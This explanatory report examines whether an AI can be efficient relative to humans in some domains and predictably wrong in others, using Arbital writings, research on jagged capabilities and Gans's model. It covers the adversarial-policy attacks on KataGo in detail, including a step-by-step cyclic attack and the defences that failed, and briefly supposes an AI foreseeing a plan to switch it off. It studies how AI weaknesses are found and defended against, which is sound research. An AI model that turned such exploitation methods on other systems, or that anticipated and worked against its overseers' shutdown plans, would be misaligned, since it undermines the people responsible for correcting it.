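# Whether AI can be efficient relative to humans in some domains and predictably wrong in others

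## What it means for an AI to be efficient relative to humans in a domain

An AI system can be much better than people at a task and still make mistakes. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, call a system efficient relative to a person in a domain if that person can't systematically predict its mistakes there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's early researchers, laid out the concept in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment. By this definition, an efficient agent "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". Explaining a mistake afterwards or making one lucky guess doesn't show that a system is inefficient, because the person has to predict the mistake beforehand with a method that works repeatedly.

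### Estimates and strategies

Efficiency has two forms. An agent has *epistemic efficiency* relative to a person if the person cannot predict in which direction the agent's estimates are off. Yudkowsky's example is a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in practically every field, estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. It may not get the exact number, but nobody should expect to know beforehand that its figure will be 10% too high. If an astronomer could reason that the figure was too high, the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and lower it. This presupposes that the agent can always learn a model of the world at least as accurate as the astronomer's. If the truth sometimes lay among hypotheses that humans can consider and the agent cannot, humans would make better predictions in those cases.

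An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to a person if the person can think of no strategy that serves the agent's goals better than the one it picks. The stock example in AI alignment is an AI whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. If somebody claims that this AI would follow plan X, a listener may notice that plan Y seems to yield more paperclips. An AI that is efficient relative to the listener will not follow X unless Y has a hidden flaw or X a hidden advantage, so the listener cannot reasonably conclude that the AI overlooked Y. Strategies are judged here only by how well they serve the AI's goals, so the best plan for making paperclips can still be terrible for people.

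Both forms of efficiency depend on who the AI is compared with. According to Arbital, a modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, who should conclude that a strange move by the program is better than it looks. A grandmaster with hours to study the position need not defer as much, because even strong programs sometimes make moves that look like mistakes and are mistakes. A companion article, Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, rates chess programs more highly. It defines "efficient" as the level at which human advice adds nothing to the machine's play, and has chess programs reaching roughly that level around 2016, when teams of a human and a program were starting to lose to programs alone. The article marks this claim as needing a citation, so the date is uncertain.

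The companion article also distinguishes efficiency from strength. A system can be strongly superhuman, with play that shocks human masters, and still not be efficient if it has "strange weak spots" where the masters can see that its moves are wrong. Conversely, a perfect tic-tac-toe program is efficient relative to humans but not superhuman, because people can also learn to play perfectly.

### The comparison with market prices

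Yudkowsky's main analogy is the efficient-market hypothesis, the economists' claim that prices already reflect the available information. He applies it to short-term prices in heavily traded markets. *Trendspotting in asset markets* (2013), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences background paper for that year's economics prize, explains the mechanism. If investors could predict that a stock would rise a lot over the next year, they would buy it at once and drive up the price until it was no longer attractive. The remaining price movements follow the news. When companies announce higher dividends, for example, their share prices on average jump that day and then wander with no clear trend, so someone who buys after reading the announcement has no predictable gain. The market is still efficient even though the price before the announcement was, in a sense, wrong.

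Nobody can tell whether stock prices will rise or fall over the next few days or weeks, but their broad course over three to five years is partly foreseeable. When prices are high relative to dividends, that ratio tends to fall in later years. A claim that the market is efficient therefore means little without a specified domain, which here includes the time horizon.

A price can move predictably without the market having made a mistake. Investors demand a higher average return for holding risky assets, so part of a foreseeable rise may be compensation for risk, though the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences leaves open how much. Similarly, if the designers of a navigation program add a few minutes to each arrival time so that drivers are rarely late, its estimates will be predictably too late, but the program makes no error at the job they gave it. Cases like these are one reason the definition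 includes the word "real".

A market or an AI system is efficient relative to humans if people can't reliably predict its errors, so the evidence for efficiency comes from people who had good reason to try and failed. Fund managers have good reason to look for mispriced assets, and researchers have generally failed to find that mutual funds earn more than their level of risk warrants. One repeatable method for predicting an AI system's errors would show that it isn't efficient, and the absence of a known method is evidence of efficiency only to the extent that capable people have looked for one.

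The market analogy covers only estimates. Markets set prices but do not choose among plans, and nobody knows how to make one design a nuclear plant that no human could improve on. Companies do choose plans, but often badly. Arbital mentions that a company's share price sometimes rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had long known to be a mistake. The investors could not make money by correcting the policy, so the mistake lasted for years. A company's share price can therefore be hard to outguess even when outsiders can see that its decisions are wrong.

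### A formal version

Yudkowsky defines efficiency in words. The formulas that follow are not his, and other formalizations are possible. Let X be the true value of some quantity, A the agent's estimate of it, and H everything that a given person knows and can work out. The estimate is epistemically efficient relative to that person if, throughout the domain,

E[X | A, H] = A

Once the person has seen the agent's figure and used everything they know, their own best guess is that same figure. It follows that E[X − A | H] = 0, so before seeing the figure, the person expects it to be neither too high nor too low on average.

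The condition includes the figure A because its value can reveal an error. Suppose the crates in a warehouse all weigh around 100 kilograms, and a scale adds random noise to each reading but is right on average. When the scale shows 140, a worker who knows the stock will expect the true weight to be lower, and the worker's estimate will usually be closer than the scale's reading.

The formula also covers forecasts. If X is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, then A is a probability. About 70% of the events to which an efficient system assigns 70% must happen, and this must hold in every subgroup that the person can pick out in advance. If the person can sort those events into one half that happens 90% of the time and another half that happens 50% of the time, the system's 70% forecasts match the overall frequency but are not efficient relative to that person.

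"Direction" in this formula means direction on average, which is weaker than it sounds. A lottery ticket that pays 1,000 dollars with a probability of one in a thousand has a fair value of 1 dollar, and an observer can be nearly certain that it will pay less than that. Yet lowering the estimate would not improve it, because the rare win makes up for all the losses. Yudkowsky similarly suspects that investors who earn steady money by selling options are collecting small gains until one large loss wipes them out.

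For strategies, let U be the agent's utility, meaning how well an outcome satisfies its own preferences. Let s be the strategy that it picks and s′ any alternative in the same domain that the person can propose. The agent is instrumentally efficient relative to that person if

E[U | s, H] ≥ E[U | s′, H]

for every such s′. H now includes the fact that the agent picked s. A chess player may prefer another move before the program plays and change their mind on seeing its choice. If the player still has good grounds for preferring their own move, the program is not efficient relative to them in that position.

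### Frequent errors and foreseeable errors

A system's error rate is a poor guide to whether it is efficient. A program that guesses the toss of a fair coin is wrong half the time, but no human can improve on it as long as it gives its guess a probability of 50%. Another program might multiply whole numbers correctly except when both end in 7, where its result is always 10 too low. On randomly chosen numbers it would fail once in a hundred times, a fiftieth as often as the coin program. But it would be inefficient relative to anyone who had noticed the pattern, because that person could predict its errors and correct them by adding 10.

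People can know less than this and still predict something about the program's errors. One user may have learned that the program fails when both numbers end in 7, but not whether its results are too high or too low. This user knows the *location* of the errors and can avoid giving the program such problems, but can't correct its answers. Another user knows the *direction* of the errors, that the results are too low, and can improve them by adjusting them slightly upwards, even without being able to work out the product. Knowing the right answer is a separate ability. Someone who can multiply 17 by 27 in their head will spot a wrong result when it appears, but may not have expected the program to get it wrong.

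Knowing where a system fails, but not in which direction its answers will be wrong, counts against its epistemic efficiency only if the system's stated confidence doesn't already reflect those failures. Suppose the multiplication program reports 99% confidence in every result. A user who knows which problems it fails on then knows that its confidence on them is far too high, which is a predictable error in a known direction. If the program instead marked those problems as beyond its ability, it would still be just as weak at them, but the user would know nothing that its output didn't already contain.

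### Vingean uncertainty

The common intuition that nobody can predict what a more intelligent agent will do is partly right. People may be unable to predict a more capable agent's exact actions and still be fairly sure of their outcome. This is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who met the problem when he tried to write about a mind greater than his own. An example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. On Elo, the standard scale of chess strength, *Superhuman isn't well specified* puts Deep Blue at an estimated 2850, slightly above the best human's 2837, while an average serious player has about 1500. (The best programs since then are near 3700.) Anyone able to predict each of Deep Blue's moves could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not do that, but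 they knew its moves would tend towards a win.

A thought experiment shows the difference between predicting a chess player's moves and predicting the result of the game. An observer assigns a probability to every legal move that Deep Blue might make in each position, and a second machine picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. The observer's predictions for each move are the same for both machines, but the observer expects opposite results from their games. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, the observer should suspect that it is unusually good, whereas a surprising move by the random machine is probably just bad.

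A foreseeable mistake is an exception to Vingean uncertainty. The observer is fairly sure what the agent will do, or at least what sort of thing, and expects it to turn out badly by the agent's own standards. This is consistent with the argument about Deep Blue, which concerns predicting *all* of its moves. A weak player who has learned one type of position that a program mishandles can predict its play there but will lose everywhere else. Go programs that beat professionals have lost to a simple strategy. A predictable action is not always a mistake, since a person who knows tic-tac-toe can often predict a perfect program's reply but cannot use the prediction to win.

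### Jagged capability profiles

Researchers call a system's capabilities *jagged* when it performs very unevenly on tasks that look similar or equally hard to people. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) brought the word into use with an experiment on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with the language model GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked 25.1% faster and produced better work than those without it. On a business case that the researchers had chosen as beyond GPT-4's abilities, its users did worse. The share of correct answers was 84.5% without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting (D3 at Harvard, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). The researchers could thus foresee a failure that many of the consultants missed even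 with the answer in front of them. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted about "jagged intelligence", describing models that solve complex math problems but get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. When Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, pointed out the paper to him, Karpathy replied that he might have come across it (O'Toole, *Phrase*, 2026). *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which".

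A system can have a jagged profile without being inefficient. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a jaggedness index that shows why. The index expresses a model's score on each task as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, cuts off extreme values, and takes the standard deviation across tasks. In the paper's two-task illustration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 and 0.47 above, for an index of 0.91. A model that beat people by the same margin at everything would have an index of 0. The index doesn't measure whether anyone can predict which problems a model will fail. A very jagged system could therefore report its own weak spots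 accurately, and even a system with an index of 0 could be overconfident everywhere.

AI performance is still very uneven across abilities. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of abilities such as metacognition and social awareness, the average range of scores across abilities was 45.27 for language models and 9.44 for groups of people, although grouping people probably hides some individual unevenness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people cannot infer where it is reliable.

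### The question

This report asks whether the same AI system can be efficient relative to a group of people in one domain and predictably wrong in another. The system is efficient in a domain if nobody in the group can predict in which direction its estimates are off or propose a strategy that serves its goals better. It is predictably wrong if somebody can repeatedly and correctly predict where it will err, or in which direction. The group must draw the boundaries of both domains before seeing any errors.

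The domains have to be defined before looking at the system's errors, because otherwise anyone could exclude its failures and call the rest efficient. They also have to be reasonably broad, since a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe and forecasts elections badly would satisfy the definition trivially. A commenter on the Arbital article argues that a superintelligence could not be efficient in some domains and predictably wrong in others, because it would predict its own biases and remove them. Another commenter objects that few arguments about superintelligence need efficiency in every domain, since people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in only some ways.

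An AI system's overseers are the people or AI systems that check its work and can correct or stop it. If a system is efficient relative to humans in some domains and predictably wrong in others, can its overseers use the predictable errors, and will those errors remain once developers know about them and train against them?

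## Whether skill in some domains rules out foreseeable errors in others

The commenter on the Arbital article who holds that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task starts from two premises. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias that it knew of. And predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions is itself a task, at which a superintelligence is by definition better than humans. Suppose, then, that humans could predict some error of a superintelligence. The superintelligence could predict it too and would already have corrected it, which contradicts the supposition. (The comment's last line has "efficient" where the proof needs "inefficient".)

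### Correcting a known bias

The first premise is plausible for an agent that aims at accurate estimates and can change them. But developers may have trained a system towards something else, such as giving answers that users like. Such a system could have a better estimate than the one it gives. Its flattering answers might not count as errors by its own standards, but someone who wants the truth could still predict which way they are biased.

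Knowledge of a bias also has to reach the part of the system that produces the answer. A company's accountants may know that its sales forecasts are always too high while the sales department keeps issuing them. Similarly, language models sometimes detect a problem in a question and answer it anyway.

An agent that knows where it errs, but not in which direction, can only lower its confidence. That is enough for epistemic efficiency but not for instrumental efficiency. A chess program may correctly rate its chances in some type of position as poor and still be unable to find a better move. If a human expert can find one, the program is instrumentally inefficient there despite its accurate rating. To cover strategies, the proof would also have to assume that the AI can find every better plan that a human can.

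### Predicting one's own errors

The second premise depends on what "superintelligence" means. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky reserves the word for a machine that is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, "across all cognitive domains", where a domain is a class of problems. The premise therefore also depends on how finely one divides problems into classes. If predicting its own errors counts as one large class, the proof fails, because a superintelligence only has to beat humans at it overall, and a human might still do better on a small part of it, such as errors about one rare disease.

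If every describable class of errors counts, even one as narrow as this system's errors on products of numbers that end in 7, the premise means that a superintelligence can predict any error that a human can. The proof then works for estimates, but anyone who doubts that an AI could be efficient everywhere has little reason to accept the premise. The definition already contains most of the disputed conclusion, although the argument is not quite circular because it still depends on the first premise to get from predicting errors to removing them.

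An AI can be a much better judge than people overall and still make errors that some of them can predict. Suppose a diagnostic system assesses patients better than any nurse, but one nurse has noticed that the thermometer in room 4 reads a degree too high. The nurse can predict that the system will overestimate fevers in that room. For a numerical example, let X be the sum of two independent parts, U with variance 9 and V with variance 1, both averaging zero. An AI that knows only U estimates X as U, and its mean squared error is 1. A person who knows only V has a mean squared error of 9, yet can predict the AI's error exactly, because that error is V.

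What would rule this out is a condition on information. Let I stand for everything the AI knows, and H, as before, for everything the person knows. If I includes all of H and the AI reports the exact expected value A = E[X | I], then

E[X | A, H] = E[E[X | I] | A, H] = A

and the estimate is epistemically efficient relative to that person. The AI thus needs the person's information and has to use it without error. Yudkowsky's point that a superintelligence could follow an astronomer's reasoning does not cover an observation that only the astronomer has made.

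Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists efficiency in every domain as one consequence of general superintelligence. The proof does not guarantee this for a system that is superhuman at only some tasks. Some skills carry over between domains. An agent that is good at statistics can compare its past estimates with the outcomes in any field and subtract its average error. This works well for tomorrow's weather but badly for once-in-a-generation events, so foreseeable errors should last longest where outcomes are slow to arrive or hard to check. Current language models also tend to be overconfident about their own success, so they don't have enough of the self-knowledge that the second premise requires.

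### Being able to find a bias and having looked for it

A system may be able to detect each of its biases by examining the right cases, but never have examined them. Similarly, a good editor who can spot any misspelling on a page can still publish a book with misspellings on the pages that nobody proofread. If questions have 20 features that can each be present or absent, there are about 3.5 billion groups of questions that can be defined by requiring each feature to be present, requiring it to be absent, or ignoring it. The system is efficient only if it has no foreseeable error in any of these groups, so finding one group with such an error is enough to show that it is inefficient.

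People also have an advantage because developers usually fix a system's parameters before release, and anyone can then study its behaviour for months. Investors who find a wrong stock price correct it by trading on it, but an AI system has no comparable mechanism for correcting the errors people find unless its developers build one.

People searching for an AI's errors have limits too. A superintelligence could run the checks that humans are likely to try. If it could also search more than all of them together and revise its answers afterwards, their advantage would mostly disappear. For weaker systems, whether a foreseeable error remains depends partly on how thoroughly the humans and the AI have each searched for it.

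### Whether "smarter in every way" is an important threshold

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Arbital's article that few arguments about superintelligence need efficiency in every domain. He took epistemic efficiency relative to someone to mean roughly being "smarter in every way" than they are. In his view, neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind when humans lose their last advantage. The only thing that does is how hard it is for humans to do anything useful.

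Christiano added that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and that he was willing to assume, as a first step, something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate. He did not explain why this helps, but one plausible reason is that such an AI would not misread its instructions in ways a graduate could have foreseen, which would prevent a class of accidents.

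Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is extremely plausible given enough raw cognitive power, and that market prices and game programs provide precedents. He mainly uses the idea, as in the paperclip example, against careless predictions that a powerful AI will do something stupid. He conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. He also remarked that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is not relevant, since it could not even play superhuman chess. This remark fits poorly with his own article, in which programs far stronger than any human still make some moves that are real mistakes. But it shows that he thinks a system can be efficient in some domains and not others.

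The two therefore disagree about how useful the concept is, but neither claims that a mixed profile is impossible. A commenter on Arbital's page on advanced agents argues that Yudkowsky often describes safety problems as hard precisely for agents that are not yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour. The commenter wants control methods that work across a wide range of capability levels. According to the page, efficiency relative to human civilization is sufficient but not necessary for an AI to anticipate any tactic a human has thought of. An AI might foresee the one tactic that matters, such as a plan to switch it off, and remain predictably wrong about many other things.

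Christiano seems right that the important thresholds can come earlier, in particular domains. Yudkowsky's reply is still good advice about the burden of proof. Someone whose safety plan depends on a capable AI overlooking an obvious move should have evidence that it overlooks such moves. His reply does not rule out such evidence, which a repeatable record of failures would provide.

### Where to draw the boundary of a domain

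If a system's defenders could exclude each error from its domain after someone found it, any claim that the system is efficient within that domain would be trivially true. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* raises a similar objection to calling an agent superintelligent relative to a goal. A rock whose goal was to behave like a rock would qualify, because it would succeed in almost any environment. Requiring the agent to outperform humans doesn't help, since a thing can outperform humans at many tasks without any intelligence.

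A usable rule is to write down the domain before testing, clearly enough that anyone can tell whether a task falls inside it before the system answers, and to specify who will look for errors. If one of these people then repeatedly predicts the system's errors on tasks inside the domain, the system is not efficient there. Its defenders may propose a narrower domain, but they must test that claim on new tasks and report how much of the original domain is left. Critics must also describe the tasks on which they expect errors and then be right about new examples, because anyone can draw a boundary around a single known failure.

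Suppose a navigation program is designed to give drivers its best estimate of their arrival time. Its developers claim that for the next six months it will be efficient relative to the city's taxi drivers on all car trips within the city. One driver predicts that trips past the stadium on match nights will take longer than the program estimates. The driver makes one such trip on each of 25 match nights and arrives, on average, 12 minutes later than estimated. If the individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, their average has a standard error of 10/√25 = 2 minutes. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the 12-minute average, and the developers' claim was false.

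The developers may now claim efficiency on all trips except those past the stadium on match nights. This exception is legitimate because a driver knows before setting off whether it applies. An exception for "trips with unexpected delays" would not be legitimate, since nobody can identify those trips at departure. If the stadium trips make up 2% of all trips and the drivers search the other 98% for several months without finding another pattern, the developers have decent evidence that the program is efficient relative to these drivers on most trips, though it remains predictably too optimistic on the rest, at least until they add the 12 minutes.

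### Gans's model of uneven knowledge

The stadium error comes from information that the program failed to use. But a system can have very uneven errors even when it makes perfect use of what it knows, as the economist Joshua Gans shows in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and the answers along the line follow a random path called Brownian motion. The difference between two tasks' answers averages zero, and its variance equals the distance between the tasks. Gans chose Brownian motion because it is rough, so a small step can change the answer noticeably, and because it keeps the formulas simple.

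The system knows the correct answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length. For a task between two of these points, it draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off its estimate. Under Gans's assumptions no better estimate is possible from the same knowledge. If the task lies at distance a from the known point on its left and b from the one on its right, the expected squared error is

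σ² = ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at the known points and largest midway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. The average error across the gap is a sixth of its length.

Anyone who knows where the gaps in the system's knowledge are can foresee where its large errors will tend to fall. That isn't enough to predict the direction of the errors, because the true answer is as likely to lie above the system's estimate as below it. The system's estimates are therefore epistemically efficient relative to everyone who knows no more than the system does, although its reliability is very uneven. An outsider with extra knowledge can do better. Suppose the system knows that the answer is 10 at both ends of a gap, so it answers 10 throughout. A specialist who knows that the answer at the midpoint is 12 will expect the system to be too low on both sides of that point. A quarter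 of the way along the gap, the specialist's best estimate is 11.

Users meet more error than the average gap suggests, because long gaps contain more tasks. Gans compares the line to a bridge on which spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The average gap that users meet is 1 + CV² times the plain average, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For randomly scattered points, CV is 1, so users meet twice the average gap and twice the error it implies. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that gives every gap equal weight will therefore understate the error users meet.

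Gans treats scaling, the use of more data and computing power, as an increase in the density of known points. Doubling the density of the bridge's supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. With randomly scattered points, CV stays at 1 at any density. Errors become smaller everywhere, but their relative unevenness remains.

### What knowing local reliability is worth

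In Gans's model, a user gains 1 − σ²/q by relying on the system for a task and 0 by doing without it. Here q is the largest expected squared error at which relying on the system is at least as good as doing without it, so q is small when mistakes are very harmful. The table applies his formulas to the bridge with q = 1. In the last column, the user knows σ² for every task and relies on the system only where σ² is at most 1.

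| Gaps per 10 units of length | Average error, each gap weighted equally | Average error over all tasks | Gain from relying on the system everywhere | Gain from relying on it selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 0.83 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.24 |
| 1, 1, 8 (one point added in the short gap) | 0.56 | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.28 |
| 2, 4, 4 (one point added in the long gap) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1, 1, 4, 4 (density doubled) | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

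With the original gaps, a company that trusts the benchmark figure of 0.83 will introduce the system, and its staff will lose 0.13 per task on average. A user who knows the local reliability gains 0.24 from the same system by using it only for the 43% of tasks that fall in the short gap or within 1.17 units of either end of the long one.

Adding a point to any gap improves the benchmark score equally, but adding it to the long gap helps users far more, almost as much as doubling the density of points everywhere. A developer who wants a better score has no reason to choose the long gap, so a known weak spot can remain while scores rise.

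Once the long gap is split, no task has an expected error above 1, and knowing the local reliability adds nothing. This holds only while people use the system for the same purposes. If they respond to the doubled density by giving it work where they can tolerate only half as much error, q falls to 0.5 and the two gains return to exactly −0.13 and 0.24.

Gans also considers a slower "reasoning" mode, which he models as one extra, noisy measurement of the right answer. The measurement helps most where the expected error is largest. If its error variance is 1, it reduces the expected squared error in the middle of the 8-unit gap from 2 to 0.67, and in the middle of the 2-unit gap from 0.5 to 0.33. The expected squared error in the longer gap is then twice that in the shorter one, down from four times.

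In practice, users aren't told how σ² varies across tasks, so they have to learn it by checking answers. Gans shows that they can learn it quickly in a narrow routine with similar inputs, but slowly in open-ended work, where one answer reveals little about the next. Cautious users also stop giving the system tasks it has failed at, so if a new version can do those tasks, they may never find out and may keep predicting failure. Gans assumes here that new versions are never worse than old ones at any task. If an update did make the system worse at a task, users would make the opposite mistake of expecting it to succeed.

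### What the model leaves out

Gans's model is theoretical, and he does not fit it to the errors of any actual system. Tasks in the model arrive at random, but an opponent who knew the gaps could always choose the middle of the long one, where the expected squared error is 2, compared with an average of 1.13.

In the basic version, known points are also equally likely everywhere, so chance decides where the system is weak. Gans mentions that if their density varied by region, some areas would stay hard. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) propose a reason the density might vary. They treat training as a limited number of adjustments, most of which go to the abilities that the training objective and the data favour. They predict that an early concentration of adjustments will forecast later unevenness, that scaling under a narrow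 objective need not remove it, and that extra objectives for neglected abilities can revive them. If the first prediction is correct, developers could locate some weak domains from training records before testing the finished system. The theory is a proposal in a preprint and would need experiments on real models to be convincing.

Everything Gans's system "knows" is true, but real training data contains popular misconceptions. For the question of foreseeable errors, this is the largest omission. Suppose the system has learned that the answer at some point is 13 when it is really 10. Its estimates in the gaps on both sides will then be too high on average, by 1.5 halfway to the next known point and by less beyond that. Anyone who knows of the misconception can foresee where these errors will occur and in which direction.

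## Go programs that beat professionals and lose to a simple strategy

The Go program KataGo appears to have learned this kind of falsehood. It plays far better than any human in ordinary games, but it misjudges one shape on the board, and skilled players who know about the shape have beaten it repeatedly.

### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can never fill both. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of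 the board wins.

KataGo, a free program by David Wu, learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, KataGo also searches through possible continuations, and this search is measured in *visits*, each roughly one position examined. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional without any search and was superhuman above 128 visits per move. They estimate its Elo rating at 512 visits to be about 4500, more than 600 points above the best human. They inferred this rating from a chain of matches between programs, because KataGo never played rated games against top professionals at that setting.

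### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It started from random play and practised against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's moves would have produced another KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query this network on any position but could not read its parameters. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to later versions and deeper search as its win rate rose.

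The first adversary beat KataGo without search by scattering stones through KataGo's territory and getting it to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the adversary more points. After its last move in these games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

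The researchers repeated the training against the patched program. For a while nothing worked, and the team considered cancelling the run, according to a comment by Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a 2023 blog post about the project. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the adversary found what they call the cyclic attack and its win rate rose sharply.

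### The cyclic attack

A human can carry out the attack as follows:

1. Place a small group of stones inside an area that KataGo controls.
2. Let KataGo surround this group, so that its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. Surround the ring loosely from the outside, while holding enough of the rest of the board for the final capture to decide the game.
4. Fill the ring's liberties one by one. KataGo usually plays elsewhere instead of defending.
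5. Capture the ring once it can no longer escape.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and began to encircle the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and the game with a move that any human of its usual strength would have found at once. Even someone who had played for only a few months might have seen it. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% most of the time and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

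KataGo thus makes two predictable errors. Its estimate of its chances is much too high, so it is not epistemically efficient relative to someone who recognises the ring. It also leaves the ring undefended when that person can name a better move, so it is not instrumentally efficient either.

The adversary beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, far more search than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

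More search helps. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits, it found a winning move at 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it did not find a correct move even with a billion visits per move. Those five are probably harder than usual, because deep search had already failed in those games.

The adversary is a bad Go player. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level, and a member of the team who was himself a novice beat it. This is hard to express on the Elo scale, where a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

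1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A score of 97.3% against KataGo implies that the adversary is about 620 rating points stronger than a program that no human can match in normal play. Yet the adversary's games against people would rate it as a beginner. A single rating summarizes average results, so it can hide a player's severe weakness against one opponent or in one kind of position.

### Other programs and human attackers

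Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. The best humans almost never beat these programs, so even low rates reveal a flaw. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* who has watched many of the games explains that the programs all misjudge the same final positions, but the rates are not higher because the adversary has memorized how KataGo in particular tends to play on the way there. Another program may happen to choose a different move and escape without having detected the danger.

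People can use the attack against other programs more easily than the adversary can. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on KGS, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they were running at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

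The human results matter most for whether KataGo is efficient relative to humans, because Pelrine knew before each game what kind of mistake the program would make, though not on which move.

Finding the method was much harder than using it. Enthusiasts and professionals studied with KataGo for three years after its release in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one exploited this weakness. Their search needed unlimited queries to KataGo's network and about 14% of the computing power used to train it. According to Gleave, about half of the experts who commented on the plan thought he was very unlikely to find such a weakness, and most of the others thought one so obviously existed that he needn't bother.

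KataGo was not efficient relative to humans even in 2021, because a novice shown a threatened ring could have pointed to the move that would save it. A careful observer could still have concluded from all those games that it was efficient, because hardly anyone had met such a position and nobody knew how to produce one on purpose.

### Three defences and what beat them

Since December 2022, Wu has started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

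In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), an overlapping team, tested this defence on later networks and added two defences of their own. They trained a new cyclic attacker against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had been practising on rings for a year. The attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, and the team then trained another attacker against the May 2024 network. This attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring, won 75% and 56% at the same two settings. Because the attackers differ, the higher win rates don't prove that the extra practice made KataGo worse, but the practice clearly did not remove the weakness.

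The team also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo gives up two stones for nothing, apparently to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier position then forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it works less well against deeper search.

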